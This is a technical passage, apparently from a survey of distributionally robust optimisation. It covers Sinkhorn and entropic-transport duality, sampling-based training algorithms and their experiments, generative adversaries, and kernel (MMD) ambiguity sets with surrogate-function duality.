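By weak duality, every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the Sinkhorn set. Wang and colleagues show that the smallest of these bounds equals the worst-case loss by constructing a distribution that attains it. The derivative of the dual objective in $\lambda$ is the budget minus the cost of the Gibbs distributions. At a positive minimiser $\lambda^*$ this derivative is zero, so the cost equals the budget and the average loss of the Gibbs distributions equals the dual value. The worst-case distribution is therefore a mixture of $N$ Gibbs distributions, one for each training point, with equal weights $1/N$.

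The theorem holds for any measurable loss, provided that the cost is finite for $\nu$-almost every destination and $e^{-c/\alpha}$ has a finite integral. For budgets above the minimum, the worst-case loss is finite if $e^{\ell/(\lambda\alpha)}$ has a finite average over the blurred copies for some $\lambda$. This condition can hold when the growth condition for ordinary transport fails. One example is squared error with a norm as the cost and a Gaussian base measure.

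Worst cases under ordinary transport need at most $N+1$ support points, but the Gibbs mixture spreads over the whole support of $\nu$, which may be more realistic when the data come from a continuous distribution. For a linear loss $a^\top z$ and half the squared distance as the cost, each training point becomes a Gaussian centred at $\hat z_i+a/\lambda^*$ with variance $\alpha$, so entropy only adds Gaussian noise to the usual shift. The worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\bar\varepsilon}\,\|a\|_2$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the budget left after adding this noise.

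### Two destinations

Suppose there are only two destinations, with penalised losses 0 and 1 and base weight one half each. The hard maximum is 1. The smoothed value is

$$\eta\log\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12e^{1/\eta}\Big),$$

which is about 0.62 at $\eta=1$ and 0.93 at $\eta=0.1$. As $\eta$ grows, it falls towards the plain average, 0.5.

At $\eta=1$, the Gibbs distribution puts 73% of the mass on the better destination. The average is then 0.73, and the entropy penalty subtracts 0.11. At $\eta=0.1$, the distribution puts more than 99.99% of the mass there, and the penalty is almost $0.1\times\log2\approx0.07$.

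If the best destination has base weight $p$, the smoothed value falls short of the maximum by at most $\eta\log(1/p)$. In a continuous space, a single destination has no weight, so the shortfall depends on how much base weight lies near the peak. For a smooth peak in $d$ dimensions, the shortfall includes a term proportional to $d$, so a temperature that has little effect on a two-point problem can have a large effect on an image problem.

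Entropic smoothing makes the value smooth in the parameters $\theta$. When a change in $\theta$ switches which of two peaks is higher, the gradient of the hard maximum jumps from the gradient at one peak to the gradient at the other. The gradient of the smoothed value is a Gibbs-weighted average of $\nabla_\theta\ell$ over all destinations, so it changes gradually. But the bound on its rate of change grows like $1/\eta$.

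### Why plain stochastic gradients are biased

For a fixed $\lambda$, up to a constant that does not depend on $\theta$, the smoothed objective is the average over training points of

$$\eta\log\mathbb E_{Z\sim K_i}\big[e^{\ell(\theta,Z)/\eta}\big],$$

where $K_i$ is the blurred copy of $\hat z_i$. Drawing samples from $K_i$ is easy when it is Gaussian. But the expectation sits inside a logarithm, so the gradient is a ratio of two expectations:

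$$\frac{\mathbb E_{K_i}\big[e^{\ell/\eta}\,\nabla_\theta\ell\big]}{\mathbb E_{K_i}\big[e^{\ell/\eta}\big]}.$$

Replacing both expectations with averages over the same few samples gives a biased estimate of the gradient. With a single sample, the exponentials cancel, leaving the gradient of the loss at one noisy copy of the data point. Stochastic gradient descent then performs ordinary training on noisy data, with no adversary.

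In the two-destination example with $\eta=1$, the correct value is 0.62, and the expected value of the estimate is 0.50 with one sample, 0.56 with two and 0.59 with four. The bias shrinks slowly, roughly halving each time the number of samples doubles. The estimate is too low on average for any number of samples because the logarithm is concave.

Wang and colleagues use a multilevel estimator to reduce the computation that large samples require. The estimate at level $k$ uses $2^k$ samples. The expected estimate at a high level $L$ equals the expected estimate at level 0 plus the expected corrections from each level to the next. The estimator picks one level at random, with probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, computes only that level's correction and divides it by the probability of picking that level. The result has the same expected value as an estimate from $2^L$ samples, but the expected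 number of samples grows only in proportion to $L$.

Each correction reuses its samples to keep the noise low. It is the estimate from all $2^k$ samples minus the average of the estimates from the two halves. In the example, the correction at level 1 is zero if both samples agree and $0.62-0.50=0.12$ if they differ. They differ half the time, so the expected correction is 0.06, the difference between 0.50 and 0.56.

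When the loss is bounded, and convex and Lipschitz in the parameters, the plain estimator needs about $1/\delta^3$ samples to come within $\delta$ of the optimum for a fixed $\lambda$. The multilevel estimator needs about $1/\delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the sample count for ordinary training and does not depend on the number of training points. A bisection search over $\lambda$ solves the problem for a fixed budget. The loss may have any shape in the data, and the method never computes a gradient with respect to the data.

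In experiments from before 2025, Wang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features that a pretrained network had computed from four image collections. As attacks grew stronger, errors rose more slowly with Sinkhorn training than with ordinary training, ordinary transport or Kullback-Leibler reweighting. Later experiments apply the idea to whole networks.

### Losses that are nonconvex in the parameters

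For neural networks, Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, remove the logarithm by adding one unknown number $s$ for each data point. For relative entropy, the identity is

$$\eta\log\mathbb E_\nu\big[e^{h/\eta}\big]=\min_{s\in\mathbb R}\Big\{s-\eta+\eta\,\mathbb E_\nu\big[e^{(h-s)/\eta}\big]\Big\}.$$

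For any fixed $s$, the right side contains only an ordinary expectation, so sampling gives an unbiased gradient. The best $s$ is the smoothed maximum. In the two-destination example, this $s$ is 0.62 at $\eta=1$, and the factors $e^{(h-s)/\eta}$ are 0.54 and 1.46. Multiplying these factors by the base weights of one half gives the Gibbs probabilities 0.27 and 0.73.

Their formulation generalizes this identity by allowing any f-divergence, the average of a convex function $f$ of the density ratio, in place of relative entropy. The conjugate $f^*$ then replaces the exponential. Each iteration draws a training point, runs a short stochastic gradient search for its $s$, and uses that value in a gradient step on the model. As in Danskin's theorem, the dependence of the best $s$ on $\theta$ has no first-order effect, so the method needs no second derivatives.

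Yang and colleagues prove that the method finds a point with gradient norm at most $\delta$ using on the order of $1/\delta^4$ stochastic gradients, the usual rate for nonconvex training. The loss may be unbounded and nonconvex in the parameters, but it must be Lipschitz and smooth in them. Both the loss and the transport cost must have bounded variance under $\nu$, and the gradient noise in the search for $s$ must have light tails. The rate excludes the loss evaluations used in this search, and the theorem requires the search to become more accurate as $\delta$ shrinks.

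The theorem also requires $f^*$ to have a Lipschitz derivative. Yang and colleagues list relative entropy as an example, but its conjugate is an exponential, whose derivative is Lipschitz only if its argument stays bounded above. The condition holds for the $\chi^2$-divergence, which averages the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1.

The experiments use LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST. Under the strongest momentum-based attack, accuracy was 72.1% with Sinkhorn training, 50.6% with an f-divergence adversary that only reweights the data, and 16.3% with ordinary training. The tests do not include ordinary transport, so they do not isolate the effect of entropy. One of the attacks also looks unreliable, because the Sinkhorn model's accuracy stayed at exactly 85.39% when the attack's Euclidean limit rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

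### Sampling from the Gibbs distributions

The ratio of expectations in the gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta\ell$ under the Gibbs distribution, so a single exact sample from that distribution gives an unbiased gradient estimate without any correction for the logarithm. Xu and Zhu (2025) base their training method on this in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They draw a training point, generate approximate samples from its Gibbs distribution, and take an ordinary gradient step on the model at those samples.

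Their basic sampler uses Langevin steps, which add noise to gradient ascent on the penalised loss:

$$z\ \leftarrow\ z+r\,\nabla_z\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,\hat z_i)\big]+\sqrt{2r\eta}\;\xi,$$

where $r$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. With small steps and enough time, the distribution of $z$ approaches the Gibbs distribution. At zero entropy the noise disappears, which leaves the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues.

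The noise helps when gradient ascent gets stuck at a point of zero gradient, as it did at 0 in the cosine example with $\lambda=0.1$. Langevin steps leave 0 immediately and climb towards one of the two peaks.

A second sampler adds birth and death of particles. It follows several weighted particles for each training point. After every Langevin step, particles with a high penalised loss gain weight and the others lose it. When a particle's weight falls below a threshold, it moves to the position of a randomly chosen survivor, and the two share their combined weight equally. This lets particles stuck on a low peak move to higher ones, but only to peaks that another particle has already found.

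If the particles stay still, their weights converge to the Gibbs proportions $e^{h/\eta}$. But the Langevin steps also concentrate the particles where $h$ is high, so together the two effects can favour the peaks more strongly than the Gibbs distribution does. Xu and Zhu cite theory that predicts faster convergence for birth-death dynamics from a good enough starting distribution, but acknowledge that nobody can verify this condition in robust training.

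They also tried Stein updates, which use no random noise. Each particle follows an average of its neighbours' gradients, and a repulsive term keeps the particles apart. The results were weak. The method was sensitive to the starting positions, and with few particles the gradients overpowered the repulsion, so the method reduced to plain gradient ascent.

For the Langevin version, Xu and Zhu prove that about $d/\delta^6$ gradient evaluations suffice to reach a gradient norm of $\delta$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that every Gibbs distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality. Under Langevin dynamics, this inequality makes the relative entropy between the current distribution and the target decay exponentially, at a rate set by the constant in the inequality. The inequality does not require the penalised loss to be concave.

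### Experiments with whole networks

Xu and Zhu trained LeNet-5 on MNIST from start to finish and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage test errors on clean images and under the strongest Euclidean attack in each experiment.

| Training method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.92 | 27.44 | 6.35 | 78.32 |
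| Penalised gradient ascent | 0.98 | 29.22 | 6.27 | 71.24 |
| Multilevel dual estimator | 1.00 | 24.20 | 14.12 | 32.00 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.92 | 21.57 | 12.09 | 27.70 |
| Langevin with birth and death | 0.92 | 20.81 | 11.10 | 26.73 |

All three entropic methods beat gradient ascent by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, but they roughly double the clean error. The further gain from birth and death is about one percentage point, similar to the variation between runs.

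Much of the advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from the noise rather than from a better adversary. With the reported settings, the blurring alone adds noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to each input value, which moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 10 across its 3,072 colour values. Gradient ascent took 20 steps of size 0.01, so it moved an image by at most 0.2 times the largest gradient norm along the way. The comparison lacks a network trained on equally noisy images without an adversary, which a fair test would include. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, Sinkhorn training was less than one percentage point more accurate than gradient ascent.

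### Updating samples and model together

Running a sampler to convergence before every model update is slow. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) describes the task as a bilevel problem, in which the upper level trains the model and the lower level contains one sampling problem for each training point. The simpler of the paper's two algorithms solves a randomly chosen sampling problem almost completely and then updates the model. It needs about $1/\delta^6$ gradient evaluations.

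The other algorithm keeps the samples between iterations. Each iteration advances the samples for a small batch of training points by one Langevin step, then updates the model with a moving average of recent gradients. The introduction gives a rate of $1/\delta^4$, but the theorem proves only $1/\delta^6$ times the number of training points divided by the batch size. The analysis also assumes infinitely many particles per training point, whereas a real implementation has a few.

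The bilevel description mistakenly defines the upper-level objective as the expected loss under the Gibbs distributions. These distributions change with $\theta$, and the stated gradient ignores that change. The gradient is correct for the smoothed penalised objective, so the algorithms still solve the intended robust problem.

In tests on MNIST, Wang found that entropic smoothing gave lower errors than ordinary penalised transport at every attack strength. An entropy weight of 0.1 worked best against weak attacks and a weight of 1 against strong ones. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.01 improved on ordinary transport, but a weight of 1 reduced accuracy on clean images to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. At that weight, the smoothing adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every colour value, which hides the image.

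### Rare destinations and high barriers

Reducing the entropy weight keeps the images recognisable but makes sampling harder. The dual estimator draws samples around each training point and relies on some of them landing where the loss is high. In the threshold example on the whole real line, with ordinary volume as the base measure, the blurred copy of the data has a standard deviation of 0.5 when $\alpha=0.5$, and about 4.6% of samples land beyond the threshold at $\pm1$. With $\alpha=0.01$, fewer than one in $10^{44}$ do.

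At $\lambda=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the temperature is 0.009, and each sample beyond the threshold receives a weight of $e^{111}\approx10^{48}$. Nearly all of the Gibbs distribution therefore lies beyond the threshold, yet any practical number of samples would miss that region, and the adversary would appear to have no effect. The multilevel estimator does not help, because it corrects the bias of the logarithm only if some samples fall in that region.

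Langevin steps do better when the loss slopes towards the high region, but they can get trapped on a peak. The time to cross a valley of depth $\Delta$ grows like $e^{\Delta/\eta}$. In the cosine example, the valley between the two peaks is about 1.18 deep, so this factor is about 3 at $\eta=1$ and about 130,000 at $\eta=0.1$. When the peaks have different heights, a sampler that cannot cross may leave most of the mass on the wrong one.

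The general guarantee deteriorates in the same way. Wang shows that if the loss varies by at most $B$, the log-Sobolev inequality holds with constant $e^{-4B/\eta}/\alpha$. For $B=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the exponential factor is $e^{-40}$, and the number of Langevin steps needed for the guarantee grows at least in proportion to its inverse, about $2\times10^{17}$. The sampler may actually need far fewer steps than the guarantee requires.

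Entropic smoothing removes the need for concavity, but sampling from a Gibbs distribution with many peaks in high dimension can be as hard as the original search. No sampler can avoid this difficulty for every network. At a low enough temperature, nearly every sample lies close to the highest peak, so an efficient sampler for all networks and temperatures would come close to solving the maximisation that Sinha and colleagues proved NP-hard for networks of rectified linear units. A higher temperature makes sampling easy by weakening the adversary and adding noise to the data.

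### Adversaries that are generative models

The methods so far let the adversary move each data point anywhere, so it can produce data that no real process would generate. In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) restrict the adversary to distributions that a chosen family of generative models can produce. The learner already has one such model, which generates possible outcomes for the current situation, such as tomorrow's demand given the last ten days of sales. The adversary adjusts the parameters of a second model to maximize the loss from the learner's decision, while keeping the second model's outputs close to those of the first.

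They measure closeness with a debiased form of entropic transport. Write $T_\alpha(P,Q)$ for the transport cost between two distributions with an entropy charge relative to $P\otimes Q$. The debiased divergence is

$$S_\alpha(P,Q)=T_\alpha(P,Q)-\tfrac12T_\alpha(P,P)-\tfrac12T_\alpha(Q,Q).$$

The subtraction makes the divergence zero when $P=Q$, so the original model always satisfies the limit if the adversary's family contains it. Estimating $S_\alpha$ requires only samples, so the method works even when the original model is a black box. For two sets of $M$ equally weighted samples and squared distance, the divergence differs from the squared Wasserstein-2 distance by at most $\alpha\log M$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can therefore raise the average loss over the generated samples by at most $L\sqrt{\varepsilon+\alpha\log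 M}$.

The algorithm takes gradient steps on the adversary's parameters, raises the multiplier when the divergence exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, and then updates the decision. The adversary's problem is nonconcave in the generator's parameters, so in practice the algorithm finds only an approximate stationary point. The convergence theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the global maximum of the adversary's problem each time and that the loss is convex in the decision. Even under these assumptions, the error bound contains a term that further iterations do not reduce.

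Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inventory problem in which rare situations can bring unusually high demand. In those situations, the average extra cost compared with knowing the true distribution was 9.01 with the method, 22.63 with the original model, and 18.41 with an adversary that moves the generated samples freely. The gain was smaller on real sales data, where the average cost fell from 1,230 to 1,203.

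In a navigation test, a robot had to cross the paths of pedestrians whose movements a pretrained network predicted. The method reduced collisions from 22 to 11 in 200 tasks, and the robot still reached its goal in 195. A simpler adversary, which reweights the predicted paths without changing them, led to 14 collisions, so the method's advantage over it is small. Moving the predicted paths freely led to 34 collisions and only 142 arrivals, which suggests that unrealistic scenarios can make decisions worse. The 200 tasks came from only 50 scenes, so they are not independent trials.

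Other generative adversaries are constrained differently. FlowDRO (Xu et al., 2024) uses an invertible network to search an ordinary Wasserstein ball, so the ball, not the network, defines the allowed distributions. Ambiguity sets based on diffusion models restrict the adversary to a generative family, but they define closeness through quantities specific to the model, such as its training loss.

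The Sinkhorn dual equals the worst-case expected loss over its own ambiguity set for any measurable loss that meets the integrability conditions, including that of a neural network. If the base measure is a probability distribution, the dual value is only a lower bound on the worst-case expected loss under ordinary optimal transport with the same budget, so it does not certify robustness against the ordinary transport adversary. The dual can be computed exactly for linear losses, for finite data spaces through a convex program, and for the linear control systems with quadratic costs that Cescon and colleagues study. For bounded losses that are convex in the parameters, multilevel estimators can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, though the number of samples needed can be enormous at low temperatures. For neural networks, nested gradients and Langevin sampling are guaranteed to find at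 best an approximate stationary point, and only under their assumptions. At practical sample sizes they are heuristics, as are birth-death sampling, Stein updates and generative adversaries.

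## Ambiguity sets built from kernels

The ambiguity sets so far limit the cost of transporting probability from one distribution to another. Closeness can also be defined by requiring every function in a chosen family of test functions to have nearly the same average under both distributions. When a kernel generates the test functions, the dual problem replaces the separate search for each data point with a search for a single function that lies above the loss everywhere. Such a function gives a bound for a loss of any shape, but checking that it lies above the loss everywhere can be as hard as the separate searches.

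### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a symmetric function that measures how similar two data points are. It must also be positive definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(x_i,x_j)\ge0$ for all points $x_i$ and weights $a_i$. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points several bandwidths $\sigma$ apart.

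Every kernel generates a space of functions. Start with the weighted sums $f(z)=\sum_ia_ik(x_i,z)$, which for the Gaussian kernel are sums of bumps, and define their norm by

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(x_i,x_j).$$

Such sums and their limits form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space $\mathcal H$. For the Gaussian kernel, slowly varying functions have small norms, while steep functions, which need large bumps of opposite signs, have large norms. The inner product of a function $f$ in $\mathcal H$ with the bump $k(z,\cdot)$ is $f(z)$.

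The mean embedding of a distribution $Q$ is its average bump, $\mu_Q=\mathbb E_Q[k(Z,\cdot)]$. Averaging the previous property over $Z$ gives $\mathbb E_Q[f(Z)]=\langle f,\mu_Q\rangle$, so this one function determines the average of every function in $\mathcal H$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two embeddings, $\|\mu_Q-\mu_{\hat P}\|_{\mathcal H}$. Its square is

$$\mathbb E[k(Z,Z')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(Z,\hat Z)]+\mathbb E[k(\hat Z,\hat Z')],$$

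where $Z,Z'$ are independent draws from $Q$ and $\hat Z,\hat Z'$ from $\hat P$. Estimating it takes only averages of the kernel over samples, with no transport plan.

MMD behaves quite differently from a transport cost. If the kernel is Gaussian with $\sigma=1$ and all the data is at 0, moving all of it to 0.5 gives an MMD of 0.48. Moving it to either 5 or 500 gives 1.41, because extra distance has almost no effect beyond a few bandwidths. Moving half the data to 0.5 and half to $-0.5$ moves every point as far as in the first case but gives only 0.20, because the two shifts partly cancel.

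A ball of radius $\sqrt2$ in a Gaussian kernel's MMD contains every distribution. A small fraction of outliers also has a limited effect, however extreme they are. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that replacing a fraction $\eta$ of the data with arbitrary points changes the embedding by at most $2\kappa\eta$, where $\kappa^2$ is the largest value of $k(z,z)$.

### Integral probability metrics

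MMD belongs to a family of distances called integral probability metrics. Each one takes a class $\mathcal F$ of test functions and measures the largest difference between their averages:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(Q,\hat P)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big\{\mathbb E_Q[f(Z)]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[f(\hat Z)]\big\}.$$

This is the MMD when $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions in $\mathcal H$ with norm at most 1, and the Wasserstein-1 distance when $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

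The bound behind the Lipschitz penalty already shows that, for any such $f$, the difference in averages cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest plan. For equality, recall that the cheapest plan solves a linear program. The dual of that program maximises $\mathbb E_Q[u(Z)]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[v(\hat Z)]$ over pairs of functions with $u(z)-v(\hat z)\le\|z-\hat z\|$. Given such a pair, let

$$f(z)=\inf_{\hat z}\{v(\hat z)+\|z-\hat z\|\}.$$

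This function has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and lies between $u$ and $v$. Replacing both with $f$ cannot lower the objective, so a single Lipschitz function is enough.

### The cheapest function above the loss

Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove a duality theorem for ambiguity sets defined through mean embeddings. For the ball of MMD radius $r$ around the sample, the worst-case loss equals

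$$\inf_{f_0\in\mathbb R,\ f\in\mathcal H}\ f_0+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nf(\hat z_i)+r\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(\theta,z)\le f_0+f(z)\ \text{ for all }z\in\mathcal Z.$$

The constant $f_0$ and the function $f$ form a surrogate that lies above the loss everywhere. The objective is the surrogate's average over the training points plus $r$ times the norm of $f$.

Every surrogate gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. If $Q$ is in the ball, the expected loss under $Q$ is at most $f_0+\langle f,\mu_Q\rangle$. Since $\mu_Q$ is within $r$ of the sample's embedding, this is at most the surrogate's sample average plus $r\|f\|$. To show that the best such bound equals the worst-case expected loss, Zhu and colleagues construct a surrogate from a hyperplane that separates two convex sets. The first set contains the pairs of embedding and expected loss that distributions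 can achieve. The second contains the allowed embeddings, each paired with a loss slightly above the worst case.

The argument does not require the loss to be convex in the data or to have a Lipschitz constant, because the constraint only compares the values of two functions at each point. The loss does not have to belong to $\mathcal H$ either. If it is convex in the parameters, training over $\theta$, $f_0$ and $f$ together is a convex problem. The theorem does assume that the loss is upper semicontinuous in the data, that the allowed embeddings form a closed convex set, and that the data space $\mathcal Z$ is compact.

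Compactness matters because without it the loss can be unbounded. With a bounded kernel, every function in $\mathcal H$ is bounded, so no surrogate can lie above an unbounded loss. The worst-case loss is then infinite at any positive radius, because the adversary can move a small enough fraction of the data arbitrarily far without the MMD exceeding the radius.

The same construction works for other integral probability metrics. For Wasserstein-1, the smallest $\lambda$-Lipschitz function above the loss is the c-transform, so the optimal surrogate gives the transport dual that Zhang and colleagues prove for general costs.

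### Chebyshev's inequality as a kernel bound

The quadratic kernel $(1+xy)^2$ on the real line generates the functions $a+bz+cz^2$. Its mean embedding records only the mean and variance of a distribution. Fixing the embedding exactly, instead of allowing a ball around it, gives the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance, which *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls the Chebyshev ambiguity set.

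Suppose the mean is 0, the variance is 0.25, and the loss is the one from the threshold example, which is 1 if $|z|\ge1$ and 0 otherwise. Because the embedding is fixed, the bound has no norm term and is just the surrogate's expected value. For a quadratic surrogate with constant term $a$ and $z^2$ coefficient $c$, this is $a+0.25c$. The function $z^2$ is at least as large as the loss everywhere and has expected value 0.25, so no distribution in the set has an expected loss above 0.25. This is Chebyshev's inequality, which here bounds the probability of being at least 1 away from the mean by the variance.

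The bound is exact here. A surrogate that gives the smallest bound must equal the loss wherever the worst-case distribution puts mass, and $z^2$ equals the loss only at $-1$, 0 and 1. Putting weight $1/8$ on each of $\pm1$ and $3/4$ on 0 gives the required mean and variance and an expected loss of 0.25. The transport version of the example has the same value because all the data start at 0, so its budget also limits the average of $z^2$ to 0.25.

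A Gaussian kernel gives a different answer. Take $\sigma=1$, all the data at 0, and an MMD ball of radius $r$. The best surrogate for the threshold loss is, to two decimals,

$$1.11+1.41\,\big[k(z,1)+k(z,-1)\big]-2.82\,k(z,0).$$

The bounding function is 0 at the origin, 1 at $\pm1$, and above the loss everywhere else. Its kernel part has norm 1.68, so the worst-case loss is at most $1.68r$, or 0.42 at $r=0.25$. The adversary attains 0.42 by moving 21% of the data to each of $\pm1$. An MMD radius of 0.25 is not comparable with a transport budget of 0.25, so anyone who switches between the two must choose the size of the set again.

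### Spaces that are too small or too large

The linear kernel $xy$ generates only multiples of $z$. Zhu and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish between Gaussians with mean 0 and different variances, so an ambiguity set that contains one contains them all. In the threshold example with mean 0, a straight line above the loss must be at least 1 at both $-1$ and $1$, so it is also at least 1 at 0. The bound is then 1, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. In the extreme case where $\mathcal H$ contains only the zero function, the surrogate is a constant, and the learner has to guard against the single worst data point.

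A very large space has the opposite problem. If we replace $\mathcal H$ with the space of all bounded measurable functions, the induced distance is total variation, and the loss itself can serve as the surrogate, with $f_0=0$. Computing the surrogate's worst-case expectation then means solving the original problem, so the dual holds but doesn't make the problem easier.

Zhu and colleagues recommend universal kernels such as the Gaussian, whose functions can approximate any continuous function on a compact set while their norms remain computable. The bandwidth must still be chosen. If it is very large, all data points look alike and the ball admits almost any distribution. A very small bandwidth makes all distinct points equally far apart, so the ball no longer distinguishes small changes from large ones. Zhu and colleagues set the bandwidth with a common rule of thumb that uses the median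 distance between data points and ignores the loss.

### A constraint at infinitely many points

The surrogate must lie above the loss at every point of $\mathcal Z$. For a fixed $f$, the smallest valid constant is

$$f_0=\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\{\ell(\theta,z)-f(z)\},$$

which is again a global maximisation of a nonconcave function. There is only one such search for each candidate $f$, whereas the transport dual requires $N$ for each multiplier. But for a deep network on images, even one is out of reach.

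In practice, one imposes the constraint at finitely many points $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_M$. These can be a grid, random draws, or perturbed training points, and they need no correct labels because the model does not train on them as examples. The resulting program is finite, and convex if the loss is convex in the parameters. It computes the worst case over distributions supported on the chosen points, so its value is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and gives no guarantee at other points.

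Checking only at the training points is especially weak, because the adversary can then only reweight them. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a single data point at 0, the loss $\max\{0,|\theta+z|-1\}$, a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=\sqrt2$ and radius $\sqrt{2-2/e}\approx1.12$. The relaxed program returns $\theta=0$ and a worst-case loss of 0. Their example then moves half the probability mass to 2, which stays within the ball and gives a loss of $1/2$, but moving all of it to 2 uses exactly the allowed radius and gives a loss of 1.

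Adding points improves the approximation when the space is compact and the loss is bounded. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* warns that outside that setting, adding points can make the answer less stable, because it comes to depend on increasingly extreme draws.

For larger problems, Zhu and colleagues instead require the average violation of the constraint to be zero under a sampling distribution that covers the whole space. They represent $f$ by random Fourier features, a fixed set of random cosine waves with adjustable weights, and update the model and the surrogate together by stochastic gradients. The average is zero only if the constraint holds almost everywhere, so in theory this change does not weaken the constraint. With finitely many draws, however, the method can miss a narrow region of high loss, as can the sampling methods for entropic transport.

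### Penalising the Hilbert norm of the loss

There is a way to avoid the infinite constraint when the loss itself belongs to $\mathcal H$. Choosing $f=\ell$ and $f_0=0$ satisfies it automatically and gives

$$\text{worst-case loss}\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)+r\,\|\ell(\theta,\cdot)\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) derives this bound directly from the embeddings. Among all functions within $r$ of the sample's embedding, the one with the largest inner product with the loss lies a distance $r$ away in the direction of the loss. The bound is not always attained, because that function may not be the embedding of any probability distribution. For example, if the loss is $e^{-z^2/2}$, the kernel is Gaussian with $\sigma=1$ and all the data are at 0, then the loss at the data is already at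 its maximum, so the worst-case expected loss is 1, but the bound is $1+r$. The constant surrogate $f_0=1$ gives the correct value of 1.

This is the kernel counterpart of the Lipschitz penalty, with the Hilbert norm of the loss replacing its Lipschitz constant. It covers fewer losses than the surrogate above. For example, it excludes the threshold loss, which the surrogate handles, because that loss is discontinuous and the space of a continuous kernel contains only continuous functions.

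The penalty also applies to the loss, not to the model, and the two can live in different spaces. If a regression function $g$ belongs to the Gaussian space with bandwidth $\sigma$, its square may not. Staib and Jegelka show that the product of two such functions does belong to the space with the smaller bandwidth $\sigma/\sqrt2$, and that

$$\|gh\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}\le\|g\|_\sigma\|h\|_\sigma.$$

For squared error against a target function $h$, the norm of the loss is therefore at most $\|g-h\|_\sigma^2$. This connects the robust problem to kernel ridge regression, which penalises $\|g\|_\sigma^2$. The Lipschitz-regularised kernel classifiers described earlier instead cap the slope of the model. The analysis also suggests penalising $\|g^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}$. In a 2019 test on synthetic one-dimensional data, this penalty gave lower errors than the usual one when both were well tuned, whether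 there were 1,000 training points with little noise or 100 points with a lot of noise.

The norm of the loss is hard to evaluate for models outside kernel methods, so Staib and Jegelka restrict the adversary to reweighting the training points, which gives a closed formula for small radii. When all distinct training points are equally dissimilar under the kernel, with $k(\hat z_i,\hat z_j)=0$, the penalty becomes $r\sqrt N$ times the standard deviation of the training losses. This restriction gives up the guarantee for new data.

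### Early experiments with surrogates

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a least-squares problem in which a 10-by-10 matrix depends on an uncertain number $\xi$ between $-1$ and 1. They trained on ten values drawn uniformly from $-0.5$ to 0.5 and tested on 500 values from a range wider by a factor $1+\Delta$, with $\Delta$ from 0 to 4. They ran ten trials. Ordinary training deteriorated quickly as the range widened. Classical robust optimisation, which guards against the worst single $\xi$, was the most stable but was less accurate when there was little shift. The kernel method, with radius 0.5, fell between the two. Even the version that checks only the training points was somewhat more robust than ordinary training, presumably because the norm penalty still has an effect.

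They also compared the test loss with the bound given by the surrogate. At $\Delta\approx1.5$, the estimated MMD between training and test data passed 0.5, and at about the same point the test loss began to exceed the bound. This agrees with the theory. But at $\Delta=1.5$ the test values run from $-1.25$ to 1.25, so a fifth of them lie outside the range on which the surrogate has to stay above the loss, and that alone could have made the bound fail.

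In a second test, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The surrogate used 500 random features, and each training step checked it at 3,000 points drawn uniformly from boxes that allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.5. Five networks were trained with each method and tested with gradient attacks on 500 images. The kernel method withstood the attacks better than ordinary training. Training on attacked images was the most robust against large perturbations, but it lost more clean accuracy than the kernel method. Uniform noise in 784 dimensions almost never resembles an attack, so some of the kernel method's robustness may come from flattening the loss around the data rather than from finding worst cases. Zhu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations, not as a benchmark.

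### Bayesian kernel sets

Later work with kernel sets has concentrated on decision problems with few variables. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, keep the MMD ball but change its centre. A sample with outliers is a poor centre, since the ball must be large to reach the clean distribution. They instead fit a parametric model, such as a Gaussian, in three steps:

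1. Reweight the sample at random, to represent uncertainty about the true distribution.
2. Find the model closest in MMD to the reweighted sample.
3. Repeat this many times and use the average of the fitted models as the centre.

The duality theorem applies unchanged, with the average of $f$ under the new centre in place of its average over the sample.

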